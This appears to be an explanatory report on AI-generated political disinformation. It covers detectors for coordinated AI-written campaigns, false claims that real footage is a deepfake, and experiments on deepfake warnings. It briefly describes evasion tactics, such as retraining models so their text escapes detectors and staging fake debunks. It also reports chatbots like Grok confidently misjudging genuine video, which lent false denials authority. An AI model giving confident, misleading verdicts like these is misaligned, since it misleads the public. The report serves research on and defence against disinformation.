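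*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in PLOS ONE in November, describes a method that estimates whether each message is AI-written, then looks for users, periods and topics in which such messages cluster. Grimme planted GPT-written messages in real streams of posts and compared several detectors. The strongest used RoBERTa, a language model that can be trained to classify text. The full method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. In real posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it found signs of increasing AI-generated content, as well as coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

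Grouping messages helps because even a mediocre detector can reveal a campaign when nobody can be sure about any single message. For example, a detector might catch 80% of AI-written messages and wrongly flag 5% of human ones. In an ordinary hour with 1,000 human messages on a topic, it would flag about 50, give or take about seven. If a campaign adds 100 AI-written messages, the count rises to about 130, well outside the usual variation.

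A jump in AI-written text does not by itself show a coordinated campaign. More ordinary people ask chatbots to polish their opinions each year, which could explain part of the increase Grimme found. Detection results for the planted campaigns could be checked against known labels, but the election posts had no such labels.

The text may also differ from anything the detector was trained on. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested eight detection methods on social media posts from ordinary language models and from models given extra training on human writing. A RoBERTa-based classifier was up to 99% accurate on posts from the ordinary models, but its accuracy dropped significantly on posts from the retrained ones. An operator who gives a model this extra training gets text that is varied and harder to detect.

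However, *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared replies from nine models with human ones and found persistent differences in topic and emotion. On Reddit, eight of the nine models differed from people in nearly all of the ten categories that best distinguished the two. These differences appeared across large collections of replies, so methods like Grimme's, which pool many messages, may work. The differences are much less useful for judging whether a single 12-word comment came from a machine.

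Cinus and colleagues used AI detection more cautiously in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of the run-up to the same US election. They identified coordinated accounts by their behaviour and only then checked whether those accounts posted AI-written text, so a voter would not be suspected just for using a chatbot to correct her grammar.

### Testing without an answer key

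Researchers seldom know which accounts in a real discussion belong to an operation, so most use accounts that a platform has taken down as their examples. This favours methods that find the kinds of accounts the platform could already find. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that comparing bots with randomly chosen users makes bot detectors look too good, because the average user hardly posts. A fairer test would compare bots with people who post as often but show no sign of coordination. It would also use a detector trained on one election and apply it to a later one, because detectors often fail when bots change personas.

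Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They added AI-written campaigns whose members they knew, so that they could check whether detectors found them. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the campaign messages were reworded, staggered or posted without links. Comparing meaning across languages identified loud campaigns, including translated ones, but not quiet ones.

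They also inserted the campaigns into a simulation in which language models played the Telegram channels. Every detector failed there because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaigns didn't stand out. Simulated channels are therefore unsuitable for testing this kind of detector until they are as varied as real ones.

The real Telegram data show that honest channels can easily look synchronised. About one forwarded message in ten went out within roughly two minutes of the original. On 13 June, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the channels posted 10,201 messages about the conflict, ten times the median for that summer.

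### How many flags would be wrong

When coordinated accounts are rare, many of the accounts that even a good detector flags can be honest. Suppose that a platform has one million accounts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are coordinated. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,000 coordinated accounts and 9,900 honest ones. More than half of the flagged accounts are honest, although the detector classifies nearly 99% of all accounts correctly.

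Suppose a detector catches 90% of coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among one million accounts, if one in a thousand is coordinated, it produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. A stricter setting misses more coordinated accounts but wrongly flags fewer of the others. If 1% of the accounts are coordinated, a detector that catches only half of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces 5,000 correct flags and 990 wrong ones. Luceri and colleagues chose a stricter setting, and they describe their results as a lower bound. A 1% error rate among their 362,000 users would have meant about 3,600 wrong flags, far more than the few hundred accounts in the clusters they counted.

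Requiring each account to show two independent signs of coordination would further reduce false positives, but it would have missed most of the CandidateY campaign, because accounts that repeated speech seldom also shared the web link. Accepting either sign catches more of the campaign but combines the false positives of both tests. It makes more sense to look for the second sign in the group as a whole. If 60 accounts post the same speech in the same second, and also have matching names and a common watermark, the case against the group is strong even though no single test catches all of its members.

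### Honest supporters and missing data

False alarms are most likely to hit organised supporters, because they most resemble a coordinated network. In the Telegram test, the meaning-based detector raised more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others. A platform that acted on them automatically could unintentionally silence one side of a conflict more than the other. Luceri and colleagues warn that governments could also use such tools to discredit or suppress dissent.

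Outside researchers also lack some of the data the method needs. TikTok's Research API supplied transcripts for only 5,690 of the 24,463 German videos. It did not link comments to the users who wrote them, so the worked example with accounts A, B and C could not be done with that data. Likes are mostly private, and reposts are slow to collect. Luceri and colleagues used an outside crawler to download the videos and their comments.

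They also tested the effect of missing data by deleting 5% or 10% of the videos at random. Depending on the trace, the method still found between 91% and 98.5% of the coordinated accounts. Real gaps harm detection more because they aren't random. Some downloads failed because TikTok had already suspended the accounts, which are the ones an investigator would most want to see.

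## Genuine footage called AI-generated

A politician caught on camera can cast doubt on a genuine recording without a network of accounts, simply by saying that AI made it. If people then refuse to believe that the recorded events happened, he gains what the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019), an early survey of the harms that synthetic video might do. The other harms they listed come instead from people believing in events that never happened.

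### How the excuse works

The argument depends on what the public knows about AI and doesn't require an actual fake. When few people had heard of deepfakes, a man filmed taking a bribe could hardly claim that the footage was fabricated. Once everybody knows that software can fabricate video, the claim is possible, and most people who hear it can't check. They can then doubt genuine recordings as easily as fakes. Chesney and Citron therefore expected the dividend to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes.

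Teaching people to spot fakes may also make them doubt genuine footage, and later research gives this concern some support. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) note that some of the most widely used measures against misinformation can make people more sceptical as well as less misinformed. The teaching is still worthwhile, because people who had never heard of deepfakes would be easier to fool with one.

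Chesney and Citron also describe a trick in which the accused person produces an altered recording that seems to contradict the accusation. This is riskier than simply denying the accusation, because it gives experts a new recording to examine and they may find that it was altered.

A denial can help a politician in two ways. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno call the first informational uncertainty in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), a summary of their experiments. The politician suggests that nobody can tell what is true any more. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating from 2012, and urged patience.

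The other route is oppositional rallying, in which the politician blames enemies and invites supporters to defend him. Jim Fouts, a mayor in Michigan, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony" and accused his opponents of releasing them to spoil a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to provide a "convenient excuse" for people who wanted to ignore an unwelcome fact, though they did not name this route. In theory, casting doubt should work best on voters without a strong allegiance, while rallying should work best on the politician's own side.

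### How much a denial should count

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose 1,000 embarrassing videos of politicians are circulating, and 20% are synthetic. Politicians deny 90% of the synthetic videos and 50% of the genuine ones.

| | Denied | Not denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

Of the 580 videos that politicians deny, 180 are synthetic. The chance that a denied video is a fake is therefore

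(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.31

A voter who knew only that a fifth of such videos were synthetic would put the chance that this one is synthetic at 20%. A denial should raise her estimate by 11 percentage points, to 31%, so she should still think the video is probably genuine. If no one denies the video, her estimate should change more, falling to about 5%, because only 20 of the 420 undenied videos are synthetic.

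The denial is weak evidence because politicians also deny so many genuine videos. If they denied only 10% of those, perhaps because voters punished anyone caught lying, a denial would raise the chance that the video is fake to 69%. Dishonest denials therefore give people less reason to believe a candidate on his word alone when he truthfully says that a video of him is fabricated.

Nobody knows what share of embarrassing political videos are synthetic. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking organisation checks. Fact-checkers pick out suspicious material, though, so the share among all embarrassing political videos is presumably lower. If that share were 5%, with the other assumptions unchanged, a denial would raise the chance that a video is fake to only about 9%.

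*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the liar's dividend as a calculation of this kind. It predicts that once most genuine recordings carry a digital signature, a form of provenance data, the dividend will fall to zero for signed recordings but rise for unsigned ones, because a missing signature will become a reason for suspicion. If 600 of the 800 genuine videos in the illustration are signed and none of the synthetic ones are, half of the 400 unsigned videos are synthetic, and a denial raises the chance that one is fake to 64%. A bystander's unsigned video of a politician, filmed on an old phone, would be easier to dismiss than it is today.

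### The American experiments

Schiff and colleagues tested how voters actually respond in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Of the participants, 11,820 read about the remarks and 3,467 watched them on video. In experiments that used both formats, the text came from a transcript of the video, so both groups got the same words.

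In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a statement in the politician's name that called the story or video fake. The researchers had written these statements and told participants so afterwards. One version emphasized how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. A control group saw no response. All participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

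Both versions of the denial raised support for the politician when the story was in writing. Averaged over the experiments, the version that spread doubt raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the rallying version by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists call an effect of 0.2 medium. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read only the story opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial.

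The gains followed party lines less closely than the theory predicts. The rallying version, which blamed the other side, raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among opponents, who apparently weren't put off by the blame.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from doubt about the scandal, since some participants may simply have liked that the politician fought back. In three experiments, belief in the scandal did not fall significantly. In the last experiment, which used a clearer question about whether the politician had really said the words, belief fell from 44% in the control group to about 35% after either denial.

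The remaining experiment compared different responses to a written story. Politicians who called the story misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. They also did slightly better than those who simply said "I didn't say it", but that difference could be due to chance. The liar's dividend may be little more than the benefit politicians got from denying scandals long before deepfakes. Or plain denials may also have become more believable now that people know about fakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

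The excuse mostly failed against video. Two experiments each tested two versions of the denial, and only one of the four results was a clear gain. The rallying version raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, while the version that spread doubt failed both times. Participants probably trusted what they had seen and heard. The wording may also have mattered, because a politician who faced a written story only had to say it was untrue, while one who faced a video claimed that someone had made a deepfake, a more specific and perhaps less plausible accusation.

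These effects may be smaller in real life. Participants saw the denial straight after the scandal, with no debate among journalists in between, and the politicians had left office, so few people had strong feelings about them. In one experiment, the researchers added a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim, and the gain in support disappeared. That gain had been only 0.08 standard deviations, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence that fact-checks solve the problem.

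### Does video still protect against a false denial?

The video results are reassuring but old. When Schiff and colleagues began, 22% of participants had never heard of software that fabricates video. By the November 2022 experiment, the one in which a deepfake claim worked, that share had fallen to 8%. Greater awareness may explain why the claim worked, but the midterm elections had also just taken place, which could have made partisan appeals more effective. Since then, convincing video generators have become available to anyone. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts now worry AI-generated campaign advertisements will lead voters to doubt what is real.

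*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports the best newer evidence, a German experiment from early 2024 with 182 people, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring through a speech, along with a claim that the politician had been drunk. They then read an invented response in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised, with half the participants assigned to each version.

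Participants rated leadership ability much higher after the false deepfake claim than after the apology. On a seven-point scale, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, while Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. These gaps average about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage over an apology in the American experiment. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

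Grohmann and colleagues had thought it premature to conclude that deepfake claims don't work against video, and they read their result as clear evidence that such claims do. The American and German results may differ partly because participants found half of the American clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have come across before. The German participants were chosen partly because they would not know the politicians.

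But the choice of comparison probably matters more. The American video experiments compared a denial with silence, while the German one compared it with an apology and had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, so the gap includes the harm from confessing as well as the benefit of lying. The German study's own analysis supports this, since only 0.20 of the average 1.22-point gap, about a sixth, was attributable to the belief that the video was manipulated. Both results could therefore be right.

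Participants in the German study also rated how manipulated each clip seemed, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided". Phelan's clip was genuine, but it averaged 4.09 among people who had just read his apology, which they took to be a confession. Slurred speech may attract unusual suspicion, since an editor can produce something like it by slowing a recording down, and Comey's clip scored lower, at 3.32. Even so, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply believe what they see.

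It would be unwise to rely on the finding that video defeats a false denial, because such denials probably work better now than they did in 2021, particularly when viewers know nothing else about the person or event. How much better is uncertain, and finding out would require repeating the American study, including the condition in which the politician stays silent, with viewers used to today's synthetic video.

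### Public figures who blamed AI

In 2023, Tesla was defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash in which its driver-assistance system was in use. The family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about remarks he had made at a 2016 conference, and a recording had been on YouTube for years. According to *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), Tesla's lawyers replied that the remarks might be a deepfake, because Musk is famous and therefore a frequent target. By that reasoning, no celebrity could be held to a recording. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath, a power voters usually don't have.

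In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Some of his supporters had already been spreading the claim online. Thousands of people, including reporters, had attended, and videos from many angles showed the same crowd. Trump used the claim to belittle an opponent rather than to escape a scandal of his own, so the usual definition of the liar's dividend doesn't quite cover it.

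Over a holiday weekend in 2025, an Instagram account about life in Washington circulated a video of someone dropping a black bag and a long white object from an upper window of the White House. On 2 September, Trump told reporters it was "probably AI-generated" because the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each, Cancryn reported for CNN. He then watched the clip on a reporter's phone and repeated the claim.

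A White House official had already told Time that the video showed "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance" while Trump was away. Newsday (2025) quoted the deepfake specialist Hany Farid, who found no AI watermark and judged the shadows physically consistent. The White House did not reply when asked about the contradiction between Trump and the official, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Trump may have sincerely believed that the windows didn't open. He also joked about the tactic that Chesney and Citron had described, saying, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI," which Smith (2025) called "pretty telling".

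That same day, Trump announced that American forces had killed 11 people in a strike on a boat he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, and published a video of it. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested on Telegram that the footage was AI-generated, citing an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. Reuters ran initial checks and found no sign of manipulation. General-purpose chatbots are unreliable at detecting synthetic video, but citing one can make a denial look independently checked. Detection software can have the same effect. One tool rated a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, "96.9% AI".

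After rioting in French cities in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron complained of "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France" and accused foreign leaders of sometimes repeating such material. ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) notes that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, so it is unclear whether he was dismissing genuine footage.

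Macron may well have been right. In a critical commentary, *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, Popular AI (2026) says that Le Monde described apparently AI-generated pictures, including one of a demonstrator dressed as the Pink Panther, circulating alongside real footage of violence and looting. Popular AI objects that a claim about unnamed images can't be checked and may cast doubt on genuine recordings that the speaker never had in mind. The objection is reasonable whatever Macron meant. Ñáñez at least named a particular video, so Reuters could examine it.

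### Fake fact-checks

An organised campaign can spread doubt before any particular video needs denying. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ProPublica and Clemson University researchers, including Linvill and Warren, reported on more than a dozen videos that claimed to debunk Ukrainian fakes. They found no sign that anyone had circulated the supposed fakes.

One of these videos placed two clips of an explosion side by side. Its captions said that Ukrainian propagandists had presented the first clip as a Russian missile strike on Kharkiv, while the second showed that the footage came from an explosion at an arms depot in 2017. The footage did come from the 2017 explosion, but the accusation that Ukrainians had passed it off as new was false. A viewer who checked the date would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest. The videos received more than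 a million views through pro-Russian Telegram channels, and an official Russian government account on Twitter shared one of them.

The frauds invented for these fake fact-checks were mostly old footage with new captions, and the fact-checks didn't claim that AI had made any of it. The method would work just as well with AI-generated video. An operator could generate an obviously flawed clip of a bombed hospital, attribute it to the other side, and then "expose" it by pointing out the flaws. Viewers would learn to distrust real footage of bombed hospitals too.

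In the earlier illustration, a campaign like this changes the voter's estimate of how many videos are fake. If she comes to believe that half are synthetic instead of a fifth, then after the same denial she will put the chance that the video is fake at 64% instead of 31%. The politician who later benefits need not have any connection with the campaign.

Fake debunks have since gained institutional backing. In 2025 the Russian state news agency TASS and an offshoot of the state-linked organisation ANO Dialog launched a "Global Fact-Checking Network", which presents itself as an international association of fact-checkers. Membership of an association proves little either way, so checking the individual debunk is more useful. A sound fact-check normally links to the post it corrects, or to an archived copy, with a date earlier than its own. In the 2022 videos, the only evidence that the fakes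 had ever circulated was the videos' own captions.

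## Denials that a video is AI-generated

In March 2026, Israel's ambassador to India, Reuven Azar, said that a video of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café was genuine. He was right, according to *Netanyahu Debunks Death Rumors with Coffee Video Amid AI Claims* (2026) and other reports, but many people refused to believe it. In October, an X account wrote that a video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing "isn't AI", although its maker had labelled it as AI-generated. Readers could not have told from the denials alone which video was genuine.

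### Netanyahu's proof of life

Early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Netanyahu went several days without appearing in public. Iranian media claimed that a missile strike had killed him, according to *Why Netanyahu released a 'proof of life' video* (Winston, 2026). On 11 March, an X account posted a video of a man who looked like him lying on a mound of rubble. PolitiFact found signs that AI had generated the video: two workers seemed to merge and another vanished. But the videos that people argued about over the following days were real.

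The next day Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war. Reporters joined by Zoom for security reasons, according to TPS's *Netanyahu Takes a Coffee Break to Swipe at Online Death Claims*. Soon afterwards, people began circulating a low-resolution freeze-frame in which he seemed to have six fingers. Older image generators were known for drawing extra fingers, so people who already suspected that he was dead took the picture as proof that AI had made the video. Others thought the blue curtains behind him looked digital.

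Tuquero (2026) checked the footage for *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* and found five fingers on each hand. The apparent sixth finger was an effect of the light on his palm, according to Βλαχάκης. Even a real sign of AI would not have shown that Netanyahu was dead, because a living politician can also publish a synthetic video.

On 15 March Netanyahu's team released a video from the Sataf café in Jerusalem. He ordered a coffee, joked that he was "dying for" one, and held up his hands so viewers could count his fingers. Chowdhury (2026) writes in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that the video "spectacularly backfired". Viewers objected to the lighting and his movements. Some asked why the cup stayed full after a large sip, and others compared his ears with older photographs. Gujarat Samachar's *‘AI-generated’ Netanyahu video fuels fresh internet speculation*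 quotes a commenter who complained of a "magical pocket" and of coffee "defying gravity".

Users also asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, and it called the video a deepfake. One reason it gave was that "the original post explicitly calls it advanced unreleased AI", NDTV reports. Netanyahu's own caption said only, "They say I'm what? Watch." Grok was probably repeating an accusation by someone else who had shared the clip. Different detection tools gave opposite answers.

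Netanyahu posted another video after Grok's verdict, according to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*. Chowdhury counts three videos that failed to end the argument.

The café video addressed the specific complaint about the press conference by showing five fingers, but it failed partly because five fingers are weak evidence that a video is real. Video generators have become much better at hands, so a viewer would expect five fingers whether the clip was genuine or a good fake.

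Viewers who search a genuine video for flaws will usually find some. Suppose they check 20 details, such as the cup, the shadows and each ear, and each detail independently has a 10% chance of looking odd because of compression, lighting or the camera angle. The chance that at least one looks odd is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Thousands of people were looking at Netanyahu's videos and could check far more than 20 details, so each new video gave them more oddities to point to.

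Better evidence came from outside the footage. The café confirmed that Netanyahu had visited, according to IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'*, and several news outlets had covered the press conference. Statements from Azar and from Netanyahu's office, which dismissed the rumours as "fake news", were also true, but a government hiding its leader's death would have said the same. The café's confirmation is stronger evidence because its staff don't work for him, though a determined sceptic could believe they were lying too. Few people will take the trouble to compare such sources. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting," the researcher Alberto Fittarelli said in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026).

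People had some reason to be suspicious of Israeli videos. A few months earlier, Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats to civil society, had found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. That finding justified checking the café video, but not disregarding the café's own confirmation.

Pro-Iran accounts promoted the rumour of Netanyahu's death, and some of them may have worked together, but coordination is not needed to explain the episode. Chowdhury blames "a feedback loop of human paranoia, broken AI tools, and misapplied forensic techniques", and unconnected people can produce all three.

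In January 2021, some supporters of Donald Trump similarly suggested that a video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake, even though he had posted it himself. Both groups had reason to hope that the video they doubted was fake, although Netanyahu's doubters were largely his enemies and Trump's were his admirers. A post from a speaker's own account is usually good evidence that he approves of a video, but it can't persuade people who think that someone else controls the account.

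### How people pass off synthetic videos as real

The Dell video began as an obvious joke. On 16 October 2026, an Instagram account that features an AI-generated person posted it with an AI disclaimer and a Spanish caption that mentioned aliens and Halloween and named the software. A week later, a second Instagram account posted it with a Portuguese caption that called it a fictional picture of a conspiracy theory that Dell is descended from reptiles. On 28 October, an X account reposted it with the words "OMG, this isn't AI. something broke her!!!"

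Lead Stories traced the clip through two watermarks still visible in the picture. It also ran ten seconds of the original through two detectors. Hive rated the clip 87.5% likely to be AI-generated. Sightengine's score started at 4% and quickly rose to 99%, so someone who tested just the opening could have used the low score to support the false denial. The maker's caption is much better evidence than either score.

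This was a flat assertion from one account, and Lead Stories reports no coordination. Its author may have been joking or sincere. The subject is only loosely political, as Dell is known mainly for philanthropy and as the wife of a computer company's chief executive. The case is still useful because every step by which a labelled joke came to be treated as real is public.

Instagram's disclaimer was attached to the post rather than to the video itself, so the clip lost it when copied to another platform, and no one had to remove it deliberately. The captions were in Spanish and Portuguese, so many English-speaking viewers could not have read them even if they had found the original posts. Viewers who are used to seeing labels on AI videos may take the lack of one as a sign that a clip is real.

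An AI label can also be hard to notice. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, released an 85-second deepfake of James Talarico. According to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*, the words "AI GENERATED" appeared on the screen, but critics said viewers could easily miss them. The committee did not deny using AI. A viewer who missed the label could still share the advertisement and defend it as genuine in good faith.

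Some fabrications include details that make them look like camera footage. In October, Lead Stories examined an AI-generated image presented as time-stamped surveillance footage from Talarico's house. The time stamp works as an implicit denial that the image is AI-generated because viewers associate time stamps with security cameras, but anyone can add one to a picture. The same trick would work in a video.

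People can also quote a chatbot to support a false denial, just as Netanyahu's doubters quoted Grok to support a false accusation. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models when it asked about fake content, including after it had published corrections. A confident answer is easy to screenshot, and the screenshot leaves out the user's earlier prompts.

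### "But it's true anyway"

When defenders of a clip can no longer easily insist that it is genuine, they can say that its message is true even if the video is fake. This claim is harder to refute, because evidence that the video is AI-generated doesn't address it. The claim can also be partly true. In September 2026, Lead Stories checked a synthetic video in which Vice President JD Vance asked for "another chance" and said that "things are bad". At a summit, Vance really had asked for "another chance". Someone who shared the fake could fairly point this out, but it would not justify the rest of the clip.

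The Republican advertisement used Talarico's past social media posts in the same way. The imitation Talarico read them aloud and appeared to comment on them. If a post is real, a voter may reasonably hold it against him, but the pleasure or pride that the imitation shows while reading it is not evidence of anything, and it can make even an accurate quotation misleading.

A real setting can make invented words more plausible too. Decode39, an Italian news site, describes an AI-generated video of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, criticising Trump. NewsGuard found that its makers had apparently used footage of a speech she gave in Rome on 3 March 2026. Someone defending the video could correctly say that the speech took place and show the original recording, but she did not make the remarks about Trump in that speech. NewsGuard counted 18 million views on X and 1.6 million on TikTok for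 four false claims about Meloni, so the figures cover more than this video. Anti-Western accounts spread the claims, but their shared politics do not show that anyone coordinated them.

The real Zyon Lewis's denial rebuts not only the fake video of him but also the fallback claim that Talarico might have abused a pupil anyway. San Antonio police also had no report of such an assault, according to Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, an openly partisan newsletter. This is weaker evidence than the denial because many victims never go to the police.

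### Has anyone organised false denials?

There is very little published evidence of a coordinated campaign to insist that a synthetic political video is real. Most cases with good evidence of coordination are about other issues, and the clearest false denial, about Dell, came from a single account.

There is strong evidence that somebody coordinated the distribution of the Talarico video, but Lead Stories quotes nobody who replied to doubters by insisting that the clip was real. Sharing the video implied that it was genuine, so the operators may have seen no need to say so. Other accounts continued to share the accusation after X suspended the original account, according to the PolitiFact article that Ravitch reposted. People who shared it after the debunking may have rejected the debunking or not seen it.

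The AI-written X accounts that Alethea investigated would have suited such a campaign well, since they specialised in replies. According to Alethea, they discussed topics including Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health policies and transgender athletes, and at one point about a fifth of their posts concerned Rachel Maddow. The evidence that the accounts were coordinated was strong, but Alethea reports no replies about whether a picture or video was AI-generated.

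An analysis found 605 copied or near-identical X posts that helped spread a false rumour linking James Talarico to a hospital, according to IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026). It found no independent proof of coordination, which is therefore only suspected. The posts were also about the rumour, not about whether a video was authentic.

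The closest example of an organised denial is Matryoshka's set of fake clips in which the reporter Brandy Zadrozny seemed to retract her work. A viewer who believed the retraction might conclude that the network's celebrity videos were genuine. The example is indirect, because a retraction could concern who ran the campaign rather than whether the videos were fake. The network usually invites doubt about its videos, rather than trying to settle it, by asking fact-checkers whether they are real.

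The record is thin, probably in part because operators have little to gain from arguing that a video is real. Viewers who see a lurid accusation that nobody has challenged may never wonder whether it was made with AI, and replying "this is not AI" raises the question. Operators may find it easier and more effective to post another clip. Real partisans will also defend a video without payment if they like its message.

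Researchers may also have missed some of the activity. Fact-checkers normally archive the original post but not the hundreds of replies under it, and those replies can disappear when a platform suspends the account. Investigators could try running Pote and colleagues' classifiers for coordinated replies on the comments under a known fake. They would then need to separate accounts that said the video was real from those that only praised its message. Until someone does this for several videos, it would be a mistake to assume that organised denials are common or that operators never use them.

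### Viewers who know the video is fake

A false denial contradicts a warning or fact-check, so any effect it has depends on how well the warning worked. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments on how well warnings work, testing whether people would still rely on a video they knew to be fake. They made their own videos, so no participant could have seen them before.

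The first experiment, in November 2022, had 175 American participants. It used a one-minute deepfake, made with face-swapping software, in which a fictional local official called John Carter sits in a bar and admits to taking a bribe, apparently unaware that someone is filming him. The researchers told 75 participants beforehand that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The other 100, a control group, watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

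Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero meaning "impossible to say". Those who had seen the deepfake and its warning averaged 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. They also thought Carter less suitable for public office. When asked to explain their answers, 53% of the warned group said he was guilty and cited the video's content, compared with 12% of the control group.

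Some warned participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 who said that the video was a deepfake. This group's average was also 0.87, and 28 of them still used the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

The second experiment, in April 2023, had 275 American participants. Some watched the deepfake and others watched a genuine recording of an actor performing the same script. Each participant saw either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or the specific warning about this video. The table gives the average guilt rating and, in brackets, the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video.

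| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deepfake** | 2.14 (87%) | 0.73 (63%) | 0.62 (47%) |
| **Genuine video** | 2.18 (90%) | 1.49 (82%) | 1.29 (66%) |

The control group averaged −0.29, and 10% of its members judged Carter guilty because of the video. Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points (2.14 + 0.29). With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. This estimate is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

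The general warning did not make people more likely to identify the deepfake as fake, but it lowered their ratings of Carter's guilt almost as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered guilt ratings among people who had watched the genuine recording. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings because such warnings seem to make people doubt videos without helping them tell real ones from fake ones.

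The third experiment, in September 2024, replaced the bribe with a much smaller offence. In a two-minute video made with generative AI, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. Of the British participants who saw the deepfake without a warning, 88% believed her guilty because of it, as did 56% of those who were warned. Among the 30 warned participants who accepted that it was fake, half still relied on the video when judging her guilt. This experiment had no version with the confession obscured, so it is harder to tell how many people would have thought Palmer guilty anyway.

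Participants tended to rely more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. In the third experiment, 24 of the 30 people who recognised the deepfake after a warning mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. People did much the same when they studied Netanyahu's coffee cup and ignored the café's confirmation. Relying on visual evidence may also make false denials more believable, since a clip without visible defects could persuade such viewers that the warning was wrong.

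Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge an important weakness in the results. Carter and Palmer were fictional, so participants had to judge whether a confession was fake within an invented story. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as a filmgoer can call a character a murderer without believing that anyone died. The written answers showed no sign of this confusion, but people don't always mention it. The first two experiments also excluded people who could not say where Carter had hidden the money. This may have removed some who stopped listening once they learned that the video was fake, which would make the video's remaining influence look larger.

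Other research suggests that the problem extends beyond confessions. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a video in which a supposed witness accused someone else of a crime, the format that Storm-1516 favours. Adding reasons to distrust the witness did not make a deepfake warning more effective. A fact-checker who has already shown that such a video is fake may therefore gain little by also attacking the invented witness's character.

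In a further study, fact-checks made participants less likely to believe fabricated videos but did not repair the damage to how they felt about the politicians, PsyPost reported in May 2026. Most of the bad feeling had faded by the end of the week. That is encouraging, but it may last longer outside an experiment, where voters may keep seeing copies of a fake and meeting people who insist that it is real.

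## How a disputed video is checked

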